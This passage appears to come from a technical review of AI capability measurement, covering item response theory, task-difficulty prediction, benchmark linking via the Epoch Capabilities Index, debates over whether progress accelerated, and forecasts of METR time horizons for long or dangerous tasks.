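GPT-4o may also have rated how hard the items were for itself. Its own successes were the easiest to predict from its ratings, with an AUC of 0.88. But on familiar tasks they were also the easiest to predict with the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so this is weak evidence of bias. The ratings also predicted the results of models from other companies. A better test would be to have several unrelated models rate the same items and see whether the predictions change.

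The choice of items also depended on AI, because Zhou and colleagues accepted only benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored below 75%. This affects which items are available for estimating abilities, but not how any particular item is rated.

### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Predicting difficulty from a task's content could save a lot of money when an AI agent may work on the task for hours. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report that running an agent once through the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. They estimated task difficulties on four coding benchmarks with the Rasch model, then trained a formula to predict those difficulties from the tasks' content. Its inputs were embeddings and a language model's ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires.

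Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - b.$$

If the model's ability is 1.2, the scaffold's is 0.3 and the task's difficulty, $b$, is 0.5, the log odds are 1 and the chance of success is 73%. Using separate abilities for the model and the scaffold makes it possible to predict the results of a new combination if each has appeared in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for new combinations was 0.93, close to the 0.95 of an IRT model fitted to all the results. The split may work less well if companies train models for one particular scaffold.

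Predicting success on new tasks was harder. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. Ratings based only on the problem statement gave an AUC of 0.79. Adding the code, the tests and a correct solution raised this to 0.85. One likely reason is that the tests can check for things the problem statement doesn't mention. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material made almost no difference.

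The method uses a correct solution, which a benchmark's designer usually has, so it can't be applied to problems that are still unsolved. Its predictions were also less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, the best AUC was 0.70 when the training data came only from the other three benchmarks.

### Good predictions of success from poor estimates of difficulty

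An AUC can be high even if the predictions contain no information about difficulty. Suppose a strong agent solves 90% of tasks and a weak one solves 10%, and someone predicts those same rates on every task, treating all tasks as equally hard. The strong agent produces 90% of the successes and the weak one 90% of the failures, so a random success usually has a higher predicted chance of success than a random failure, and the AUC is 0.90.

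Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated this problem in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), using 415,470 results of AI agents on 17 benchmarks that covered software, mathematics, web browsing, office work and other fields. Assigning the same difficulty to every task gave an AUC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

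Ge and colleagues' AUC of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the improvement over their baseline of 0.72 is more informative. Zhou and colleagues made predictions for each AI model separately, so differences in ability between models couldn't raise their AUC figures, though differences between easy and hard benchmarks still could.

Krsteski and Meyer instead tested whether their predictions ranked the tasks within each benchmark in the same order as difficulty estimates from the Rasch model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason about each task without attempting it, then measured how uncertain five small language models were about each next word of that reasoning. If a model gives each of four words a 25% chance, its uncertainty is 2 bits. They combined these measurements with embeddings and facts about the task and benchmark.

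The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with estimated difficulty, or 0.225 on benchmarks left out of the training. Text length alone gave about 0.1 in both cases. In a related test, the predictions identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time, or 60% if the benchmark was new, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions are accurate enough to help a designer choose among many draft tasks, but not to determine how hard a particular task is. The estimated difficulties also contain errors, so even an ideal method wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

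Krsteski and Meyer suggest that large gaps between predicted and estimated difficulty could reveal faulty tasks, and they give two examples from SWE-bench Verified. One task, whose instructions lacked necessary information, was much harder than predicted, and another, which some models had probably seen in training, was easier. But both tasks had the same predicted difficulty, close to the benchmark's average, so the examples show only that one task was hard and the other fairly easy, which was already clear from the agents' results.

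### What human time leaves out

Task features would be especially useful if they explained why AI systems succeed at some two-hour tasks and fail at others. One candidate is fuzziness, where the goal or the standard of success is unclear. Suppose an AI system completes 60% of clear two-hour tasks and 20% of fuzzy ones. It will succeed at 56% of the tasks in a test where 90% are clear, but at 40% of the tasks in a job where only half are clear. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

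One researcher looked for simple properties that make some of METR's tasks easier for AI, with little success. GPT-5.4 explored each task's files and tools and graded about 25 features, mostly yes or no, such as whether an agent could easily check its progress, whether known methods were enough and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared these grades with how far four AI models' success rates were above or below the rates predicted from how long the tasks take humans.

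The three features the researcher named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Only one feature, whether known methods were sufficient, had a statistically significant effect, and only barely, on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence that such features don't matter. METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can score, so they vary too little in fuzziness to show its effect well. The grades were also only yes or no, so a task that needs one small new idea gets the same grade as one that needs a scientific breakthrough. GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions, which might have shown how much new thinking a task required, and the researcher checked only a limited number of its grades. Errors in the human times would also have made real effects harder to detect.

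The null results don't contradict Ge and colleagues' success with similar ratings. They predicted a task's whole difficulty, including the part that human time would explain, whereas the researcher tried to predict only the rest. A stronger test would include hand-scored tasks from outside software and use graded scales instead of yes-or-no answers.

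## Putting benchmarks and years on one scale

Few benchmarks come with demand ratings or human completion times. Most published results are percentages on tests built by different people in different years, and no model has been run on more than a fraction of those tests. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore usually requires putting separate tests on one scale. Psychometricians call this linking, and they do it using items or solvers the tests share.

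### How a link works

Suppose two models have abilities of 1.0 and 2.0 on one test's scale and −0.5 and 0.5 on another's. The second scale's zero is at 1.5 on the first, so adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty on the second test converts them to the first scale. An item of difficulty 2.0 on the second test then has difficulty 3.5, which is directly comparable with the difficulties of items on the first.

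The two models were one unit apart on both tests. If they had been two units apart on the second, the analyst would have had to halve that test's scores as well as shift them. Shifting and rescaling can always make two shared models' scores match, whatever the tests measure, so checking the link requires a third shared model. If the third model scores 3.0 on the first test but the link predicts 2.4, either the scores are noisy or the tests measure different things.

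Two tests can't be placed on one scale if they share no items or solvers. If the models of 2020 took only one test and the models of 2026 took only another, each test's zero would be arbitrary, so the data would fit enormous progress and no progress equally well.

Few models can be used to compare tests from years far apart, because old models score near zero on the new tests and new models score near 100% on the old ones. Analysts therefore connect such tests through a chain of links between tests from the intervening years. If each of $k$ links has an independent standard error of $s$, the standard error of the whole chain is $s\sqrt{k}$, so nine links with an error of 0.2 each give 0.6. Errors in the same direction add up faster. If companies train on each year's shared items and this shifts all nine links by 0.2 in the same direction, the chain is off by 1.8.

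### Why equal percentages can mean different things

A percentage score doesn't show how difficulty varies across a benchmark's items. Sun and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty. A model's score is its chance of success on each item, given that item's difficulty, averaged over all the items.

Suppose two benchmarks fit the Rasch model. In one, the narrow benchmark, every item has difficulty 0. In the other, the split benchmark, half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3.

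| Model's ability | Score on the narrow benchmark | Score on the split benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |

Going from ability 0 to ability 1 adds 23 percentage points on the narrow benchmark and 5 on the split one. A score of 75% means an ability of about 1.1 on the narrow benchmark and 3 on the split one.

Sun and colleagues rescale a benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then calculate how far its items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. This distance was at least 0.10 on 10 of 25 popular benchmarks. They also prove a limit on how much an uneven spread can distort the gap between two models' scores. If that gap changes by at most 50 percentage points over the whole range of difficulty and the distance is 0.10, the gap on the benchmark is within 5 points of the gap on evenly spread items, so the benchmark can't reverse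 a true lead of more than 5 points.

If a benchmark has no items of a certain difficulty, a model that improves only on such items may get the same score, however many times someone repeats the test. Sun and colleagues filled some of these gaps in difficulty by rewriting items to a chosen difficulty. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21–39%.

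These measures don't put benchmarks on a common scale, because each benchmark is rescaled separately. A task in the middle of the range on a school arithmetic test is far easier than one in the middle of the range on a research mathematics test. Comparing difficulty across benchmarks still requires a way to link their scales.

### The Lexile scale

Reading tests offer a precedent for tying a scale to something outside the tests. The Lexile scale, which many American schools use, rates both readers and texts. A computer calculates a text's difficulty from its sentence length and how common its words are. The designers fixed the scale by putting beginners' primers at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1200. A reader whose rating matches a text's should understand about 75% of it.

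Because the formula rates passages without data from readers, a test made from new passages can be placed directly on the scale, even if no pupil has taken both it and an old test. This avoids the error that builds up when tests are linked in a chain. The method works only as well as sentence length and word frequency predict what people understand, and philosophical writing can be very hard to follow even when its sentences are short and its words are common.

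Nobody has such a formula for AI tasks in general. The demand ratings and predicted difficulties in the previous section are attempts at one, but they lose accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. People have also tried to tie AI scales to another outside quantity, human time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to link AI benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. To make sure that the benchmarks had models in common, they left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

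The equation is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope. The slope is shallow if the benchmark's items vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Some benchmarks' scores don't fit this curve at any slope. For example, the score on the split benchmark above rises in two steps with a nearly flat stretch between them.

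Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 then scored about 2.7. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and the margin for every other model applies to its position relative to these two.

Ho and colleagues used average scores because few benchmarks publish results for individual items. But with averages, arbitrary choices about how to group items into benchmarks can affect the result. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered both, each item would count twice as much.

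The evidence that one number is enough is fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves accounted for 81% of the variation, though Ho and colleagues had fitted the curves to those same scores, so the figure doesn't measure how well they predict new ones. The exceptions formed a pattern in which several Claude models did better than predicted at software repair and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch had found a second dimension of this kind in an earlier analysis of nearly the same data and called it "Claudiness". Models that are strong at coding will therefore rise in the index if Epoch adds more coding benchmarks.

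Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates its difficulty. Items that every solver fails have a more severe form of the same problem.

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian method that gives each model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The index also has versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these can't show long-term trends in separate fields, because Epoch adjusts their values to be comparable with the general index.

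### Converting index scores into hours

A score of 150 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI gives it some meaning with a chart of the percentage that a model with a given index value should get on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tried to convert the index into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both numbers and tested it on the rest, where the $R^2$ was 0.85. The formula, in minutes, is

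$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}.$$

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Combining benchmarks was useful for predicting time horizons. The 18 benchmarks with enough data to make predictions on their own had a median $R^2$ of 0.62, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than always guessing the average.

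The conversion is much less reliable beyond the range of the data. Ho and colleagues extended the index along its trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula is based on horizons of a few hours at most, and an error of only 0.1 in capability changes the result by 45%. The formula also assumes that a step in capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor at every length. Nguyen and Fithian found that this doesn't hold between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody knows whether it holds for tasks that take months. Epoch AI seems aware of this, since it writes in its *FAQ* that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon "at the time of ECI's launch".

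A forecast from February 2026 shows how much a conversion can depend on other models' results. One forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and used it to predict the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had published them. Opus came out far ahead, mainly because of a very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also scored high on ARC-AGI-2, and this made the benchmark look easier. Opus got less credit for its score and Codex moved slightly ahead, although neither model's own results had changed.

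### What breaks a link over time

A link depends on the shared items or solvers being the same in both tests, and this condition fails when items leak. Suppose newer models have trained on the items that connect the 2025 test to the 2026 test, which makes those items one logit easier for them. An analyst who keeps the old difficulties will rate every newer model one logit too able. The unleaked new items will also seem one logit harder than they are, because the models will do worse on them than their inflated ratings predict.

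Saturation also makes shared items useless because small changes in score near the top have large effects. On a benchmark with 200 items, going from 100 correct answers to 101 changes the log odds by 0.02, while going from 198 to 199 changes them by 0.70, about 35 times as much. When models are near the top, one lucky guess or one wrong official answer can shift a link substantially. Replacing saturated tasks is expensive if the new tasks need human times. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baseliners for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and probably cost more than a million dollars.

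The software around a model can change too. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These differences in time horizon were within the margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. Epoch's index has more of this problem, since many of its scores come from outside testers who gave different models different tools. If people test each new model with the best tools of its year, the index will count progress in the tools as progress in the models.

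Repeating the old tests under new conditions would solve this, but companies retire old models. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2, couldn't use the new tools without major changes.

A simple shift cannot join the scales of METR's two suites, because the same models are further apart on one than on the other. In the earlier table of horizons, GPT-5's horizon on the first suite was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or four doublings. On the revised suite it was 59 times as long, or almost six doublings. An analyst would have to stretch one scale to match the other, and the choice of which to stretch would determine how fast AI appeared to have improved. For its long-term trend, METR put the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 next to the new ones. The doubling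 time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, because the oldest models largely determine the slope of that trend line. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The harder suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 needs another link of the same kind.

### The axis problem

Even a perfect link does not show whether equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3, so progress looks steady. Raising $e$ to the power of each score gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The models stay in the same order, but the yearly gains are now 4.7 and 12.7, so progress appears to accelerate. Taking square roots of the original scores instead gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress appears to slow down.

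Of the two best-known graphs of AI progress, Epoch's index has risen along fairly straight lines, while METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, bends sharply upwards. Since the index matches the logarithm of the horizon, the two graphs show largely the same trend on different scales. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that neither scale is the right one and that nobody knows what the right one would be.

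The logistic curve sets the size of each interval. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve matters little for the overall picture, but thinks the related assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, matters more. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

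Lewis also points out that people choose benchmarks to separate the models of their own time. New benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to train models in those skills. They also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks do. So the index may have shifted towards what the newest models are good at, which would make progress look faster.

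Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure capability. When tasks get harder for people in equal steps, the time people need seems to multiply rather than grow by equal amounts. Steady improvement in AI would then produce an exponential rise in minutes because of how human times behave. Taking the minutes literally also gives strange results. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so that one update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

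Epoch replies that its index is linear and that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this only asserts what Lewis denies. A stronger reply is that a unit has a definite meaning in the Rasch model, where gaining one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor. Lewis accepts this for a benchmark that fits the Rasch model, but says that the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly are not the same as mathematical ability. That is true, but it applies to ranking AI models as well as to measuring the gaps between them. Anyone who infers from test results that one AI model is better at mathematics than another has already accepted that the questions measure something relevant.

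Axes can also be compared by how well they forecast. Someone can draw a line through past scores on an axis, extend it, convert the result back into benchmark percentages, and check those a year later. If straight lines on the index predict new scores better than straight lines on other axes, forecasters should use the index, whether or not its points are equally impressive.

Some comparisons also hold however the axis is stretched or squeezed. If one company's models took twelve months to go from 130 to 140 and another's took six, the second company was faster over that range, because rescaling the axis affects both companies alike. Comparing progress in different periods is harder because the models were usually at different levels, so rescaling can affect one period more than the other.

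### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Most claims that AI progress has accelerated compare periods in this way. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores over time and estimated from the data where they met. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, making it 1.95 times as steep. A later update, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, reports a similar acceleration of 90%. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

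This method often finds accelerations that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real doubling of speed and the method always detected it, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence to identify possible accelerations to investigate.

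Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, compared their predictions with the following six months, then added another observation and repeated this. It covered four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML. On the first three, a single straight line predicted badly. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise rate.

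WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch suggests that progress didn't speed up there because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies hadn't trained for. Lewis argues instead that WeirdML couldn't favour reasoning models as the index could, because it is one fixed benchmark that separates models less sharply than the newer ones. Lewis adds that METR's suite, like the index, combines different kinds of task, in its case very short ones and longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models got past the short ones, and the index and the time horizon might agree because they share this flaw.

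Both explanations fit the WeirdML result, but the records of individual companies help to tell them apart. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist looked at each company's best models separately and found that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at the time, although by mid-2025 they had passed through many of the same scores. A stretch in the axis should have affected both companies' models when they reached it. The difference between the companies is therefore good evidence against a pure stretch, but not against a tilt, because OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models and would have gained most from benchmarks that favoured them.

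### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards. Few scores connect this data with Epoch's public data, so the two indices aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks and that mathematics has more influence on the upper part of Epoch's.

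METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on its index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises this as capabilities advancing at twice the rate, which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

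The axis problem applies here because Anthropic's recent models are all higher on the scale than its earlier ones. If a point near the top of the index takes about half as much improvement as a point lower down, there was no acceleration. Points near the top could take less improvement if Anthropic had added internal benchmarks on which its newest models were improving especially fast. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

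The shape of the rise is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of models, was 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it. This looks partly like a single jump from building a bigger model. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the rise, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the points quite well. Extrapolating that version for a year gives a noticeably lower score than extrapolating a slope 1.9 times as steep.

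METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have been later than OpenAI to adopt large-scale training of reasoning models. The rate of improvement roughly doubled once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Either cause would make the index's line steeper, so the index can't be used to tell them apart. It would help to know whether Anthropic's older models do unusually badly on the most recently added benchmarks, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

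## Using difficulty to forecast dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies want to know in advance when an AI system will be able to break into a power company's network, help someone make a biological weapon, or do AI research without people. A trend in general capability doesn't answer this, even if everyone agrees on its slope, because someone still has to connect it to a particular act. That takes five steps:

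1. Name the tasks that the act requires. To extort money from a hospital, for example, an attacker has to get into its network, reach the patient records, lock them before anyone notices, and collect a payment.
2. Place each task on a scale of difficulty.
3. Place current AI systems on the same scale.
4. Extend the trend to estimate when a system will be able to do the tasks.
5. Translate success at the tasks into real-world risk. This depends on how many people try, how often they can try again, how well the target defends itself, and what the same people could do without AI.

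The tasks that worry people most are often ones that no AI system can do yet, which limits the choice of difficulty scale. Scales estimated from AI results give only a lower limit on the difficulty of such tasks, and counting the bits of expert help an agent needs shows only how far that agent is from success. Most forecasters therefore measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans.

An act that requires several tasks can't be more likely to succeed than the hardest of them. If an AI system has a 90% chance of completing each of four tasks, and the chances are independent, it completes all four about 66% of the time. If its chance on one of them is 10% instead, it completes all four about 7% of the time, and no improvement on the other three can raise that above 10%. A time horizon averaged over many kinds of task can therefore poorly predict when AI systems will be able to complete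 the whole act.

### Task length before anyone measured it

Forecasters used task length for years before METR began timing people on tasks. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One of its main quantities was horizon length, roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The horizon is almost zero for predicting the next word in a text, but might be a year for running a company.

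Cotra assumed that the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the length of each training example. If a model needs the same number of examples either way, training on examples that last a day takes 86,400 times as much computation as training on examples that last a second. Nobody knew which length applied, so Cotra spread the estimate over lengths from seconds to years, and the forecast depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each length.

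This horizon length is a property of training, whereas METR's time horizon describes what a finished system can do. The two turned out to be quite different, since language models trained mostly to predict the next word became able to do tasks that take people hours.

Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", proposed in 2023, is closer to METR's measure. An AI system is a t-AGI if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short passage of text, and a one-year AGI could do nearly everything. Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's, since it covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts. A system with a 27-hour horizon in software might not be a one-hour AGI if it grades philosophical arguments worse than people do.

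### How long until a month-long task

According to METR's November 2026 results, from Kinniment and colleagues, the best public systems have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a harmful act requires a software task that would take a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If $D$ is the doubling time, the wait until the horizon reaches the task is

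$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{167}{27}\right).$$

The logarithm is 2.63, so the horizon has to double 2.63 times, which takes 9.5 months. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Wait in months |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| The true level is 2.3 times lower | 13.8 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18.4 |
| Both of these changes | 26.8 |
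| As in the first row, but with an 80% chance of success | 17.8 |

The factor of 2.3 is the error ErnestScribbler calculated for a suite whose baseliners were all unusually fast or slow. Seven months is the doubling time Kwa and colleagues first reported. The last row assumes that the log odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. The dates in the table run from September 2027 to early 2029, although every row uses the same task and the same kind of trend.

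An error in the starting level adds a fixed delay of 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the current rate. The effect of an error in the growth rate increases with the number of doublings needed, so it matters more for distant targets. For a task of ten working years, about 20,000 hours, the wait is 34 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 67 months if they double every seven. Neither calculation allows for difficulty rising unevenly with task length above 30 hours, where METR's older suite had no tasks.

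A 50% chance is also an arbitrary standard for a harmful act. With the same slope of 0.6, a system with a 27-hour horizon has a 17% chance of completing a 167-hour task. An attacker who could try ten times would have between a 17% and an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts by one system at one task mostly have the same outcome. A cautious defender would want to know when the chance stops being negligible, which on these assumptions happens well before the horizon reaches the length of the task.

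### Whether a month-long task is one task

Long tasks may be easier for AI systems than their length suggests, because people can divide them. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that projects get easier to divide as they get longer. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game divides a little better, but its parts keep affecting one another. Dividing a project among several people may be the fastest way to finish it if it would take one person a month, and projects of several years nearly always have to be divided.

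If every long project could be divided into shorter tasks, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding a whole project in ways that written instructions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

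One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Suppose one person would need 1,000 hours to search a company's software for weaknesses, but 100 people could finish in 12. The team's time is a much better guide to when AI agents will be able to do the search, because anyone who can run one agent can usually pay to run a hundred. By contrast, when a mathematician spends a year proving a single conjecture, even a large team might have needed about a year. A forecaster who measures both tasks by one person's hours will predict too late a date for the search relative to the proof.

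### Forecasts checked against results

Several people's forecasts of METR time horizons are now old enough to check. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The best horizon passed eight hours between November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12. The fast scenario was therefore three to six months early.

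The much-discussed scenario *AI 2027* was further off. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another forum user then pointed out that the scenario's steepest curve showed four hours by the end of 2025, which would have required an almost tenfold increase in under five months. Even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

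In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for AI time horizons at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Doubling Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon every seven months would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth looked faster. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

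METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March revision, but it comes from a new suite of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as AI systems improved. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at least sometimes on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks rated above eight hours. Cotra's March forecast was about the kind of task in the old suite and may have been right about those tasks, but that suite can no longer measure the best systems.

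The change of suite also makes it hard to check the trend. Going from five hours in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later means doubling every five months, rather than every 3.6. This may be because the new suite gives last year's models shorter horizons than the old one did, or because the two figures cover different periods or models. An analyst who applied the 3.6-month doubling time to the old five-hour figure would have forecast about 50 hours.

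Simply extrapolating the recent trend did well. According to Greenblatt, horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. Extending GPT-5's horizon at the 135-day rate gives about 25 hours by the date of METR's November results, while the 210-day rate gives 11. This is some evidence for relying on recent trends over both the long-run average and predictions of sudden acceleration. But it is only one comparison, and the successful rate was easier to choose afterwards than it would have been in 2025.

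### The companies' own figures

The forecasts above concern horizons on METR's tasks, which may differ greatly from horizons in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's own researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

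OpenAI published new figures in November with an updated method. The first two rows of this table show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are estimates from a logistic curve drawn through the two points for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

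| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are very rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Success rates rose by a similar number of percentage points in both groups, which made the curve flatter.

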